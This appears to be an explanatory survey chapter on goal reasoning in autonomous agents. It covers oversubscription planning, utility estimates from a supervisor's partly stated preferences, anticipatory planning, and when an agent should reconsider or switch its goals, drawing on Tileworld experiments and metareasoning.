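Such a crude estimate rules out few plans, so Sapa-PS uses a more accurate one. It simplifies the problem by assuming that actions never delete facts, builds a plan for all the goals, and then removes goals whose action costs exceed their value. Finding the best plan for this simplified problem is itself NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Sapa-PS uses a good plan instead, so it can no longer guarantee an optimal result.

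Even this pruning requires evaluating goals together. Suppose two more photographs are worth 6 each and share a detour that costs 20. Removing only one saves nothing, because the other still needs the detour, so a planner that tests goals one at a time keeps both and loses 8. Sapa-PS therefore also tests groups of goals, up to a chosen size. Adding goals one at a time can instead leave out goals that are worth pursuing together. If the detour costs 10, neither photograph is worth adding alone, but adding both gains 2.

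Some earlier planners chose a set of goals first and planned for it afterwards. Such a planner would fail if it chose all four of the truck's deliveries, because the truck has only three packages. Checking the goals in pairs wouldn't reveal the conflict, since the truck can make any three of the deliveries. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which uses a language model to explain such conflicts to users, defines a minimal unsolvable subset as a set of goals that the agent can't achieve together, but where dropping any one makes the rest achievable. The four deliveries form such a set, so the operator can resolve the conflict by giving up any one of them.

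### Planning with partly stated preferences

These planners take each goal's utility as input. An agent that creates goals during a mission has to estimate their utilities itself, often without knowing everything its operator cares about. *Hybrid Goal Selection and Planning in a Goal Reasoning Agent* (Floyd, Roberts and Aha, 2018) combines such estimates with partial satisfaction planning.

Each goal has a type, which records whether achieving the goal is likely to help (1), harm (−1) or not affect (0) each of several factors. Their simulated missions use four factors and four types of goal that the agent can create:

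| Goal type | Time | Agent's safety | Information | Humanitarian help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispose of a dangerous device | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Talk to someone with information | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Investigate a suspicious place | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take a detour around a damaged path | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The operator, whom Floyd and colleagues call the supervisor, gives each factor a weight between 0 and 1. The agent may learn only some of these weights, because the supervisor mentions only what seems relevant, speaks imprecisely, hasn't thought about a factor or deliberately withholds information. The agent estimates the utility of a goal with a weighted sum:

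utility = C₁f₁p₁ + … + Cₙfₙpₙ

where fᵢ is the goal's expected effect on factor i, pᵢ is the weight the supervisor has stated, and Cᵢ is a constant. The agent can ignore a missing weight or replace it with a fixed value.

Suppose the constants are all 1, and the supervisor has stated weights only for time (0.5) and information (0.1). If the agent ignores the missing weights, it calculates the utility of investigating a suspicious place as −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. But if the supervisor's unstated weight for humanitarian help is 0.9, the true utility is 0.5, and the agent will pass up a goal the supervisor would have wanted.

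The agent works in a six-step cycle.

1. It receives a goal from the supervisor or creates one in response to an event.
2. It classifies the goal as hard or soft. The supervisor's goals are hard unless the supervisor says otherwise, and the agent's own goals are soft.
3. It estimates the goal's utility.
4. It adds the goal to its current set if the goal is hard or has a utility above zero, and otherwise ignores it.
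5. If it has added the goal, it makes a new plan for the whole set. The plan must achieve every hard goal and includes soft goals that are worth their cost.
6. It carries out the plan until another goal arrives.

Floyd and colleagues compared four versions of the agent under identical conditions, with 25 repetitions of 1,000 trials. In each trial, the agent had to reach a place on a grid with obstacles, and eight random events gave it chances to adopt further goals. The supervisor's four true weights were random, and the agent received anywhere from none to all of them, each rounded to low, medium or high. The score was the true utility of the soft goals achieved, minus a penalty for every action and another for failing to achieve the supervisor's goal.

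| Version | How it treats new goals | Mean score per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Chooses among them while planning | 30,693 |
| Only High Utility | Keeps those it expects to be very valuable, as hard goals | 4,136 |
| All Hard | Adds all of them as hard goals | 2,375 |
| Initial Only | Ignores them | −3,442 |

The last score is negative because the supervisor's goal earned no points, while the actions it required carried penalties. All Hard did very well in some trials and very badly in others because a single unachievable goal left it without a plan. Floyd and colleagues attribute the Hybrid version's lead over Only High Utility to cases like the photograph, where a goal of modest value is close to a more valuable one.

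The size of that lead is hard to interpret because the two versions differ in two ways. Hybrid chooses goals while planning, and it also considers every goal with a positive estimated utility, whereas Only High Utility discards most of them. A version that kept all of these goals and then planned for them separately would show how much of the lead comes from joint planning. A version that knew all the supervisor's weights would show how much the missing preferences lower performance.

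The scoring rule also favours the agent's assumptions about the world, because it uses the same kind of formula and the same table of effects as the agent, with the true weights in place of the stated ones. Investigating a place therefore earns points for information even if there is nothing to find. The experiment tests whether the agent can cope with missing and rounded weights, but not with a wrong table of effects or with preferences that don't fit the formula. The simulated supervisor also chose at random which preferences to state. A real supervisor would probably mention the most important ones first, which might make the agent's task easier, but might also forget something that matters.

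When preferences are incomplete, a planner can instead offer several plans and let the user choose, as in *Planning with partial preference models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2009). This avoids guessing the weights, but it requires an available operator, which an underwater vehicle usually doesn't have.

### Goals that have not arrived yet

An agent can prepare for goals it doesn't have yet. Burns, Benton and colleagues (2012), in *Anticipatory On-Line Planning*, consider a dispatcher who receives requests for drones to fly over strips of land. A reactive planner starts planning only when a request arrives, while an anticipatory planner might send an idle drone towards an area where requests are likely.

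Their planner uses the technique that Paredes and Ruml later applied in Harvester World, but it samples future requests instead of the positions of food and enemies. It draws N possible futures from an estimate of how likely each kind of request is, and takes the action a with the lowest value of

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + (1/N) Σ cost(s′, futureᵢ)

where C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and cost(s′, futureᵢ) is the cost of the best plan for the i-th future.

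Burns and colleagues tested the method on 100 sets of requests on a 7 × 7 grid, with one to three drones. They scored results on a scale where 0 matched a simple greedy planner and 1 matched a planner that knew every request in advance. The reactive planner often scored 0. The anticipatory planner reached a median of up to 0.52, although in some configurations it did worse than the greedy planner in as many as 14 of the 100 cases. The second test involved a factory machine whose damaged parts could all be fixed in one repair, so anticipation could mean waiting for more damage before stopping the machine. The anticipatory planner again outperformed the reactive one.

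The method has a systematic bias, because it plans for each sampled future as though that future were certain. Suppose the next request is equally likely to come from the north or the south. If the survey vehicle waits, serving the request will take 7 units of effort. If it leaves now, it must turn north or south before the request arrives, and serving the request will take 5 units if it turns the right way and 15 if it doesn't. Leaving therefore takes 10 units on average. But the planner picks the right direction in each sampled future, so it estimates 5 units and chooses to leave. Drawing more samples doesn't correct this error.

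Speed is another difficulty. Burns and colleagues tailored their planner's estimates to each test world. Fuentetaja, Borrajo and de la Rosa (2018) point out that a general-purpose planner may be too slow to solve so many sampled problems in the time available at each step. They propose several alternatives that work in any domain and found them more efficient and effective than reactive planning in several benchmarks. In the same journal issue, Pozanco, Fernández and Borrajo address how to estimate future goals. According to the issue's editorial, *Special issue on goal reasoning*, their system learns models that predict when goals will appear.

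Looking only one task ahead needs less computation. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot receives tasks one at a time and chooses the state in which to leave the world after each. It minimises the cost of the current task plus the average cost of the next, which it estimates with a learned model. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) extends this to robots that share a space. When a cleaning robot has to clear a table, the quickest plan is to put a dirty bowl on the nearest counter, but this blocks the counter and leaves the cook without a clean bowl. The planner adds up the expected costs for all the robots, so the cleaner washes the bowl and puts it by the sink. In simulated restaurants with three robots, this reduced the total cost by 20.5% compared with planning for each task alone, and by 6.7% compared with robots that anticipated only their own tasks. In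 simulated homes with two robots, the reductions were 10.4% and 4.5%. Each robot knew how likely each of its tasks was, information that an agent in a new environment would first have to collect.

### Planning at several levels

A separate goal reasoner may seem unnecessary if a planner can choose among goals and anticipate new ones. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) extends the case that Paredes and Ruml made with Harvester World. In its game, a navy ship protects four cargo ships from hidden submarines. The ship has no list of goals, only penalties, such as 1 for moving and 80 for the loss of a cargo ship. It samples possible submarine positions and plans five steps ahead, and it starts patrolling without being instructed to.

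Over 200 random worlds, this planner had lower costs than ships that followed fixed patrol routes or moved to defend a cargo ship after an attack. Only a version that could see the submarines did better. McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE, the goal-driven autonomy agent whose results they dispute, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better. They fairly point out that although ARTUE performed worse in earlier tests without its goal reasoning component, this doesn't show that every agent needs one.

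A grid of 49 squares and a horizon of five steps are also far smaller than a real mission. For larger problems, Paredes and Ruml suggest two uses for a high-level planner besides setting subgoals. The first is to restrict the search. If the high-level planner decides that the survey vehicle should pass through regions 1, 2 and 5, the low-level planner considers only routes through those regions. This saves a great deal of computation but excludes a good route through region 3. The second use is more flexible. The high-level plan serves only to estimate the remaining cost, so the low-level planner tries the suggested regions first but can still leave them. Paredes and Ruml present these arrangements as speculation, apart from the last, which their Harvester World planner already resembles. When the high-level planner sets subgoals, it decides what the low-level planner should pursue, which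 is much of what a goal reasoner does.

### The cost of choosing jointly

An agent with 20 soft goals has 2²⁰ possible sets to choose from, more than a million, and it can't know what a set is worth without planning for it. In the worst case, though, finding a plan with a given net benefit is no harder than ordinary planning, since both problems are in PSPACE.

Planners can convert a problem with optional goals into one where every goal is compulsory. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) identifies a translation by Keyder and Geffner as the usual method in practice. It lets the agent incur a penalty, equal to the goal's utility, instead of achieving a goal. An ordinary planner then minimises the total of action costs and penalties. In the survey example, achieving both goals gives a total of 34, surveying without the photograph gives 30 + 12 = 42, and doing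 nothing gives 100 + 12 = 112. Subtracting each total from 112 gives the net benefits of 78, 70 and 0.

*In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Katz and Mirkis, 2016) shows that finding an optimal plan in oversubscription planning remains hard even under the strictest limits studied on how a problem's variables interact and how many values each can take. Some of the same limits make net-benefit planning easy.

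An agent on a modest computer therefore needs shortcuts. The simplest is greedy selection, in which the agent considers goals in order of value and keeps each one that still fits. Smith notes that this works reasonably well for an Earth-observing satellite, because the resources an observation uses hardly depend on the order. It works less well for a rover, because the resources it uses to reach a goal depend on where it has just been.

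For such cases, Smith first solves a simpler problem. The rover's targets become towns with prizes, and the planner looks for a route that collects the most prize money on a fixed amount of fuel. A full planner then uses this route to decide which goals to pursue and in what order. In preliminary tests with 10 to 100 rocks, this typically improved the result by 10% to 30% over greedy selection, and the simpler problem took at most 0.3 seconds to solve. The advantage was small where targets were plentiful and disappeared when the rover had ample resources.

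The route problem can include other things that goals share. If an instrument uses a lot of energy to warm up, the planner can make two copies of the map, one with the instrument on and one with it off. Each additional such instrument doubles the size of the map, so the shortcut stays fast only if the goals interact in few ways.

When an agent already has a plan and its budget shrinks, it can drop goals without planning again. In *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026) look for the most valuable part of an existing plan that still works and fits the new budget. This suits space missions, where operators may prefer skipping a task to uploading commands that nobody has checked. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Still, their best method solved all 266 test problems within 30 minutes each, including one with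 a plan of 3,537 actions. A leading oversubscription planner, applied to the same task, solved 154 to 169 of the problems, depending on the budget.

Deleting actions from a plan can't produce one that takes a different route. If the survey vehicle's budget falls from 34 to 20, it no longer has enough budget for the survey, but it could still make the separate trip to the wreck, which uses 15. That trip isn't part of the original plan, so the vehicle would have to replan to find it.

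## Deciding when to reconsider the current goal

Reconsideration means using time or computation to decide whether to keep the active goal, and commitment is an agent's tendency to keep that goal without re-examining it. The survey vehicle could reconsider after every sonar reading by formulating new candidate goals, estimating their utilities and planning for all of them again. It would seldom pursue the wrong goal for long, but it would use much of its time and battery on choosing. An agent has to decide how committed to be before it compares any goals, because the comparison is the work it is trying to avoid. A discrepancy can trigger reconsideration, but most discrepancies don't justify the time and computation required.

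### Why intentions should resist reconsideration

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention into a design for software agents. It starts from the problem, also raised by Rao and Georgeff, that the world changes while an agent deliberates.

Plans reduce the amount of deliberation an agent needs. Someone who plans to attend a meeting this afternoon has a definite problem to solve, which is how to get there on time. They can ignore invitations to be elsewhere at that hour and arrange the rest of the day around the meeting. These benefits depend on the plan lasting. If they asked themselves every ten minutes whether to attend, they would have to consider each invitation on its merits and could not safely arrange the rest of the day. Bratman and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited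 computing power should have plans that are fairly resistant to reconsideration.

They also think that plans should be partial, because an agent can't foresee the details. If a plan to buy a book leaves open how to pay for it, spending all one's cash at lunch doesn't conflict with the plan, as it would if the plan were to pay in cash. A partial plan therefore conflicts with fewer events. If the survey vehicle has committed to surveying the region but not to the order of the strips, a fishing boat on the next strip gives it no reason to reconsider whether to survey.

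Some philosophers object that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani (2024), in *Intention reconsideration in artificial agents* (*Philosophical Studies*), replies that this matters little to a designer, because even if the objection is right, a program can store intentions separately and use them differently from desires.

### The filter and its override

In the design that Bratman and colleagues propose, one component suggests options for completing the current plan, and another suggests options in response to changes in the world, including ways to avoid new threats. A compatibility filter then checks whether the agent could carry out each option alongside its existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation. The agent drops an incompatible option unless it meets one of the conditions stored in a separate component, the filter override. If it does, the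 agent suspends the part of its plan that conflicts with the option and weighs the two against each other. It may still decide to keep the original plan.

For the survey vehicle, photographing an object beside the current strip would be compatible with the survey. The vehicle would normally ignore the option of retreating because that would be incompatible with the survey, but the designers could make a reported ping an override condition.

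The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. For example, it might compare only times and places, and reject any option that overlaps with an intended action. Such a filter will make mistakes, and Bratman and colleagues accept that it may be "leaky", letting through some incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

They call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override and bold when it doesn't. Either can be a mistake. In their example, a robot called Rosie goes to repair a computer terminal with a faulty display, carrying a new picture tube because tubes often burn out.

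| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast control is off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, repair is only slightly better and deciding took time |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the deliberation changed nothing |
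| A spare tube of an inferior kind | Uses the tube it brought | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Uses the tube it brought | No, a little thought would have paid off |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would delay important work | Uses the tube it brought | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie knowingly passes over a better part. Bratman and colleagues do not count this against its design, because finding the better part would have taken more effort than it was worth.

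They argue that no override can avoid every mistake. Making the override more sensitive wastes more deliberation but misses fewer opportunities, so the right setting depends on the stakes. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever a cheaper repair appears. If the available tubes are nearly identical, Rosie should ignore the alternatives. An override that always triggered at the right moment would have to predict the result of deliberation, so the agent could adopt every option that triggered it without deliberating.

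### Experiments in Tileworld

Martha Pollack (not the philosopher John Pollock) helped create that design, and in 1990 she and Marc Ringuette built a simulator called Tileworld to test it. In Tileworld, an agent moves around a grid with obstacles and pushes tiles into holes to earn points. Holes appear and disappear as the agent works, so it must keep deciding whether to finish filling the current hole or go to another.

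As Cariani describes it, their more careful method of deliberation gives each hole h a likely value,

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, tᵢ))

where dist(a, h) is the distance from the agent to the hole, and dist(h, tᵢ) is the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it. The override ignores the distances. It triggers when the new hole's score exceeds the current one's by more than a threshold v.

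Suppose the agent is heading for a hole that is worth 6 points and is 4 squares away. The two tiles needed to fill it are 1 and 3 squares from the hole, so its likely value is 6 / (4 + 2 + 6) = 0.5. With v = 2, a new hole worth 9 points triggers the override. But if that hole is 16 squares away and its tiles are 3 and 4 squares from it, its likely value is only 9 / (16 + 6 + 8) = 0.3, and the deliberation is wasted. A new hole worth 5 points doesn't trigger the override, even if it is 1 square away and both its tiles are 1 square from it. Its likely value would be 5 / (1 + 2 + 2) = 1, twice that of the current hole.

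Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld and replaced the override with a fixed schedule for reconsidering goals. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, their bold agent only after finishing its current task, and a third agent after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agent did best when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time on deliberation, while the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

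Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, give more detail on where the ranking changes. They used a 20-by-20 grid, in which the agent fills a hole by walking to it, and varied the rate of change from 1 to 80. They measured effectiveness, the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent was more effective above that. As planning time rose from 0 to 4 steps, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell most, because it made a new plan after every move.

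This result is partly puzzling, because if planning takes no time, the cautious agent should lose nothing by replanning, even in a world that changes slowly. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should keep its plan when little is likely to change. That explains why replanning would seldom help, but not why it would do harm.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated Kinny and Georgeff's test in a richer world. The original Tileworld offered only one kind of goal, which left the agent little to deliberate about. In the new version, the agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles of tiles. It earned more points for tiles that matched a hole's shape. It could carry several tiles at once, but doing so burned fuel faster. The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination.

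More committed agents tended to be more effective, but only up to a point. Beyond certain levels, further commitment brought no improvement and further caution did no more harm. The advantage of the most committed agent over the least committed one also depended on the rate of change:

| Rate of change | t statistic for the difference | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | P < 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | P < 0.0025 |
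| 10 | 5.73 | P < 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | P < 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | P < 0.0005 |
| 50 | 2.26 | P < 0.02 |
| 60 | 0.71 | P < 0.25 |

The t statistic measures the difference relative to the random variation between trials. The difference itself also rose to a peak and then fell, without ever becoming negative. Pollack attributes this rise and fall to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few options arise and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. As the world speeds up, deliberation hurts performance more, which favours commitment. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so missing a good one matters more.

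Unlike the other two experiments, this one found no rate of change at which the cautious agent did better. The experiments used different worlds and scales for the rate of change, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The results probably disagree because of the time deliberation takes. The cautious agent clearly beat the bold one when planning took no time, whereas Pollack's agents had harder choices to make while time passed. If so, a designer has to know how long deliberation takes as well as how fast the world changes.

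### The value of a computation

Decision theory offers a way to combine these two quantities. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after deducting the utility lost by deliberating. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, trace the idea from Good to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) treats each computation as an action with its own utility. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, such as deciding whether a question is worth thinking about.

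At any moment, the agent has a default action, which is the best one it has found so far. It can carry out that action or perform a computation d that may replace it with another action, a_d. The value of the computation is

V(d) = U(a_d) − U(default) − TC(d)

where TC(d) is the cost of the time it takes. The agent performs the computation with the highest value for as long as any has a positive value, and then carries out its default action.

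The agent has to compare the default action with a possible replacement using the estimates it will have after the computation, because the default is already the best action by its present estimates. It doesn't have the later estimates yet, so it uses their expected values, based on how similar computations have turned out before.

If the computation confirms the default action, the first two terms cancel and the agent has only paid the cost. Reconsidering a goal is therefore worth

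qG − K

where q is the chance that it will change the goal, G is the average gain when it does, and K is its cost. Suppose that reconsidering costs the survey vehicle 2 units and gains 30 when it changes the goal. During an ordinary stretch of the survey, the chance of a change is 5%. The expected return is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which is less than the cost, so the vehicle should carry on without reconsidering. An alarm then raises the chance to 40%. The return is now 12, and reconsidering is worth a net 10. The vehicle breaks even at a chance of 2/30, or about 6.7%.

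The same figures show the value of a good override. In a hypothetical set of 100 occasions when the vehicle could reconsider its goal, it should change the goal on 5. The alarm sounds on 10 of the 100 occasions, including 4 of those 5.

| Policy | Times it reconsiders | Changes it makes | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reconsider | 100 | 5 | 150 | 200 | −50 |
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
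| Reconsider after an alarm | 10 | 4 | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Reconsider in exactly the right cases | 5 | 5 | 150 | 10 | 140 |

Most of the alarms are false, and one real case in five is missed, yet the alarm still achieves most of the gain of a perfect override. This assumes that the missed cases are no worse than the others. If a missed case is a hostile vessel that sinks the vehicle, the average gain of 30 is the wrong figure to use.

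Without an alarm, the agent has to reconsider by the clock. Suppose its goal becomes wrong at an average rate of λ times a minute, and each minute spent on a wrong goal costs c. If it reconsiders every T minutes, a wrong goal lasts for T/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is roughly

K/T + λcT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2K/λc). With K = 2, c = 1 and one change every 100 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes. If the world changes four times as fast, the interval halves to 10 minutes. If reconsidering costs four times as much, it doubles to 40. The formula is reliable only when the interval is short compared with the time between changes, but it captures the main pattern: faster change favours caution, and costlier thought favours commitment.

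Working out the value of every possible computation would take longer than deliberating, so Russell and Wefald make two simplifying assumptions. The agent considers only single computations, not sequences, and it values each as though it would have to act immediately afterwards. These assumptions can make the agent stop deliberating too early. Suppose the survey vehicle must estimate an unknown vessel's course and then its type before it has reason to change its goal. Making each estimate reduces utility by 2, and having both results would add 12. The first estimate can't change the goal by itself, so the agent values it at −2 and never starts.

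### Setting the policy while the agent runs

Schut and Wooldridge used this account to build an agent that adjusts its own commitment. In the earlier experiments, the designers had fixed the policy in advance, which is a poor choice if they don't know what the environment will be like. Their agent runs the usual loop of a belief-desire-intention agent:

```
repeat:
   observe the world and update beliefs
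   if reconsider(beliefs, intentions) is true:
      generate options and choose among them
      if the current plan no longer suits, make a new one
   carry out the next action in the plan
```

Everything depends on the function "reconsider", which should return "true" only when deliberation is worth more than the next action. The agent has just one computation to consider, which is deliberation itself. In Tileworld, it estimates the two values from distances, with a shorter distance counting as better:

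```
reconsider:
   d = distance to the hole the agent is heading for
   e = average distance to a square on the grid,
       divided by the estimated number of new holes
       since the last deliberation
   if d < e, return false
   otherwise, return true
```

Here e is a rough guess at the distance to the closest new hole. Suppose the average distance is 10 squares and the agent's target is 4 squares away. After one new hole, e is 10 and the agent carries on. After three, e is about 3.3 and it deliberates. The agent doesn't see when or where holes appear before it deliberates, so it estimates the number of new holes from the rate at which the world changes, which it knows.

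The researchers compared this adaptive agent with the bold and cautious ones over 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every rate of change. As planning became slower, its effectiveness approached the bold agent's, and the two were similar when planning took 4 steps. The adaptive agent also made far fewer moves, which Schut and Wooldridge count as a further advantage. Fewer moves are an advantage if moving uses fuel, but an agent doesn't move while it is planning, so part of the difference may only reflect the time it spent on new plans.

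The adaptive agent became less committed as the world changed faster, as the theory predicts. But it also became less committed as planning became slower, although slower planning should normally make an agent deliberate less. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a longer planning period, so replanning sooner becomes attractive. Another possible explanation is that the Tileworld version of "reconsider" leaves out the time lost to deliberation, which counts against deliberating in their general theory. More new holes appear during a longer planning period, and this makes the agent more likely to deliberate. The missing term may be why the adaptive agent lost its lead over the bold one when planning was slow.

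The agent's designers also had to tell it how often holes appear, and that rate stayed the same throughout each run. Schut and Wooldridge proposed that later agents learn such rates themselves.

### Thinking and acting as a Markov decision process

A more general treatment uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. One way to find the best policy is value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly applies the update

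V(s) ← maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

until the values settle. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Marc van Zee and Thomas Icard adopted this model in *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning* (2015). Their agent has a policy for a decision process that keeps changing. At each moment, it either acts, by taking the action given by its current policy, or thinks, by running value iteration again on the current process. An old policy corresponds to an old intention. It was the best policy when the agent computed it, but it becomes less suitable as the world changes. The task is to learn when to think and when to act, based on the environment's characteristics. Because the general problem is complex, van Zee and Icard simplified the environment to a Tileworld and developed several strategies for it.

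The choice between thinking and acting can itself be a Markov decision process. Its states have to describe both the world and the agent's current policy, and its actions are "think" and "act". In principle, this overcomes the short-sightedness of Russell and Wefald's method, because a solution values whole sequences of computations. For the survey vehicle, estimating a vessel's course would be worthwhile as the first of two steps. But the decision problem becomes vastly larger. A grid of 100 squares with four moves from each has 100 positions but 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies. A practical agent therefore has to replace the full description with a few summary features, such as the time since it last thought.

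Such models also tend to assume that the agent knows a lot about its environment. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), recent studies of human metareasoning have focused on planning problems in which the agent already knows the true probabilities and rewards and only has to find the best policy. The paper extends the approach to agents that are still uncertain about their environment. An underwater vehicle usually has this uncertainty, since it doesn't know how often hostile vessels appear.

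### The regress

Deciding whether to deliberate also takes deliberation. If an agent should reconsider its goal only when that is worth the effort, it must first calculate whether it is. It seems that the agent should also work out whether this calculation is worth the effort, then whether the second one is, and so on without end.

The usual answer is to stop at a level of reasoning that requires almost no thought. In the example with 100 occasions, the alarm policy had a net benefit of 100 units before subtracting anything for checking the alarm. The vehicle has to check it on every occasion, so if each check reduces the benefit by 1 unit, nothing is left. If each check reduces it by 0.01 units, the total loss is only 1 unit. Another level of reasoning about when to check the alarm could then save at most 1 unit, so there is no point in adding one.

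Someone still has to choose the alarm that makes the agent reconsider its goal, but they can do so before the mission. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* notes that the agent may solve this higher-level problem as it runs, or an earlier process such as evolution or development may already have solved it. For a machine, that earlier process is design. In their survey, Schut and Wooldridge describe a related approach, bounded optimality, which looks for the agent that behaves as well as possible with the computing power it has. The designers then judge the agent by its overall results, and the agent need not justify each decision to think.

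Bratman gives a similar answer for people in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*. He emphasises cases in which someone keeps an intention without deliberating about whether to keep it. In his view, this is rational if it comes from a reasonable habit of reconsideration, and a habit is reasonable if it has good consequences overall.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had objected to moral theories with this structure, arguing that it is mere "rule-worship" to keep a good rule when breaking it would clearly do more good in a particular case. The same objection applies to an agent that keeps an intention out of habit when dropping it would be better. Bratman tries to answer it by restricting the theory to cases in which the agent doesn't deliberate, since such an agent isn't following a rule against its own judgement. The restriction doesn't settle what an agent should do once it has noticed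 that a change would be better, but by then it has done most of the work of reconsidering.

A reconsideration policy fixed in advance has the weakness that Schut and Wooldridge wanted to remove, because its designers may have misjudged the environment. Bratman and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent occasionally adjusts its own override, raising the thresholds if it notices that much of its deliberation is fruitless and lowering them if it notices many missed opportunities. Fruitless deliberation is easier to detect because the agent has a record of it, whereas it may never learn what an ignored option was worth.

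### Using the determinants of preference

Cariani rejects the metareasoning account and proposes a different basis for the override. The criticism concerns a later Tileworld model by Schut and colleagues that uses the same comparison of distances. The model considers the number of new holes and the agent's average distance from the squares of the grid, but the value of deliberating also depends on many other things, such as how many points the new holes are worth and how close they actually are. More fundamentally, Cariani doubts that the comparison is metareasoning in any interesting sense, since the agent only tests two features of its surroundings. Calling any decision to start thinking "metareasoning" would explain very little.

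Cariani also does not want the override to compare the overall desirability of the two options. Deliberation consists mostly of working that out, so the agent would save almost no computation. Comparing points alone takes little computation but suits only one task. For example, an agent that has 99 points and needs exactly 100 should pay attention to a nearby hole worth 1 point, even if its current target is worth 5.

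Cariani's solution is to look at the separate factors that make an option desirable, which the article calls determinants, and to use only those that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. An incompatible option triggers the override if, for at least one known determinant dᵢ,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

where τᵢ is a threshold specific to that determinant. In Tileworld, the determinants could be points and distance. Suppose the agent is heading for a 5-point hole when a 7-point hole appears. The difference is 2 points, so the agent deliberates if its threshold for points is below 2. For the agent that needs exactly 100 points, "reaches 100" could be a determinant in its own right.

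The agent compares only options that answer the same question, such as which hole to fill next. It also does not have to deliberate by adding up these determinants. It could judge options in a complicated way and also have a quick, approximate model of what usually matters to those judgements. Cariani takes this idea from research on explaining machine learning systems, where a simple program approximates the behaviour of an opaque one.

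The survey vehicle's determinants might be data collected, energy used and safety. A ping lowers its estimate of how safe it is to continue, so retreating becomes much safer by comparison, and that difference in a single determinant triggers the override. This works as long as the vehicle keeps a running estimate of the danger. If it had to investigate the vessel first, safety would not be a known determinant, and the override would not include it.

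Looking at factors one at a time can trigger the override for a worse option and miss a better one. Suppose an agent values options by adding up four factors, each with a threshold of 2. An option that is better by 3 on one factor and worse by 5 on each of the other three triggers the override, although it is worse by 12 overall. An option that is better by 1.5 on all four never triggers it, although it is better by 6 overall. Cariani accepts that any override will predict deliberation imperfectly, so a few such cases don't refute the proposal. How much they matter depends on how often they occur. Cariani reports no experiments but calls for simulations comparing the account with its rivals.

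Cariani also doesn't specify how high the thresholds should be. Designers can use the value of a computation to set them, so the two accounts are more compatible than the criticism suggests. Suppose records from earlier missions show that deliberation changed the goal in 4% of cases where an option was better by 1 point on some factor, and in 9% of cases where it was better by 2. If deliberating loses 2 units of value and changing the goal gains 30, deliberation is worthwhile when the chance of a change is above 6.7%. The designers should therefore set the threshold between 1 and 2 points. The agent then only has to compare the factors, without estimating the value of thinking.

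## Deciding whether to switch

Once the survey vehicle has started to reconsider, it has to compare its active goal with a rival. The comparison should cover only what lies ahead. If R is what the agent can still gain from a goal and C is what it would still have to spend, the agent should switch when

R(rival) − C(rival) − S > R(current) − C(current)

where S is the cost of the change itself, such as turning round or stowing an instrument. Anything the agent has already spent is a sunk cost. It is gone whichever goal the agent pursues, so it belongs on neither side.

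In the running example, continuing is worth 60 − 200p, where p is the probability that the vessel is hostile. Retreating is worth 40, so the vehicle should switch when p exceeds 0.1. The 40 already accounts for the extra travel and delay, so subtracting a separate S would count them twice. Valuing the loss of the vehicle at −100 instead of −300 raises the threshold to 0.2, but p reaches 0.32 after one ping, so the vehicle should retreat whichever figure the operator uses.

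### Effort already spent

Suppose the ping comes when the vehicle has finished eight of its ten strips and used 24 of the 30 units that the survey requires. Only 6 units remain, so continuing is now worth 84 − 200p. If the vehicle retreated and came back, it would also have only two strips left, so the value of retreating rises by the same 24, to 64, and the threshold is still 0.1.

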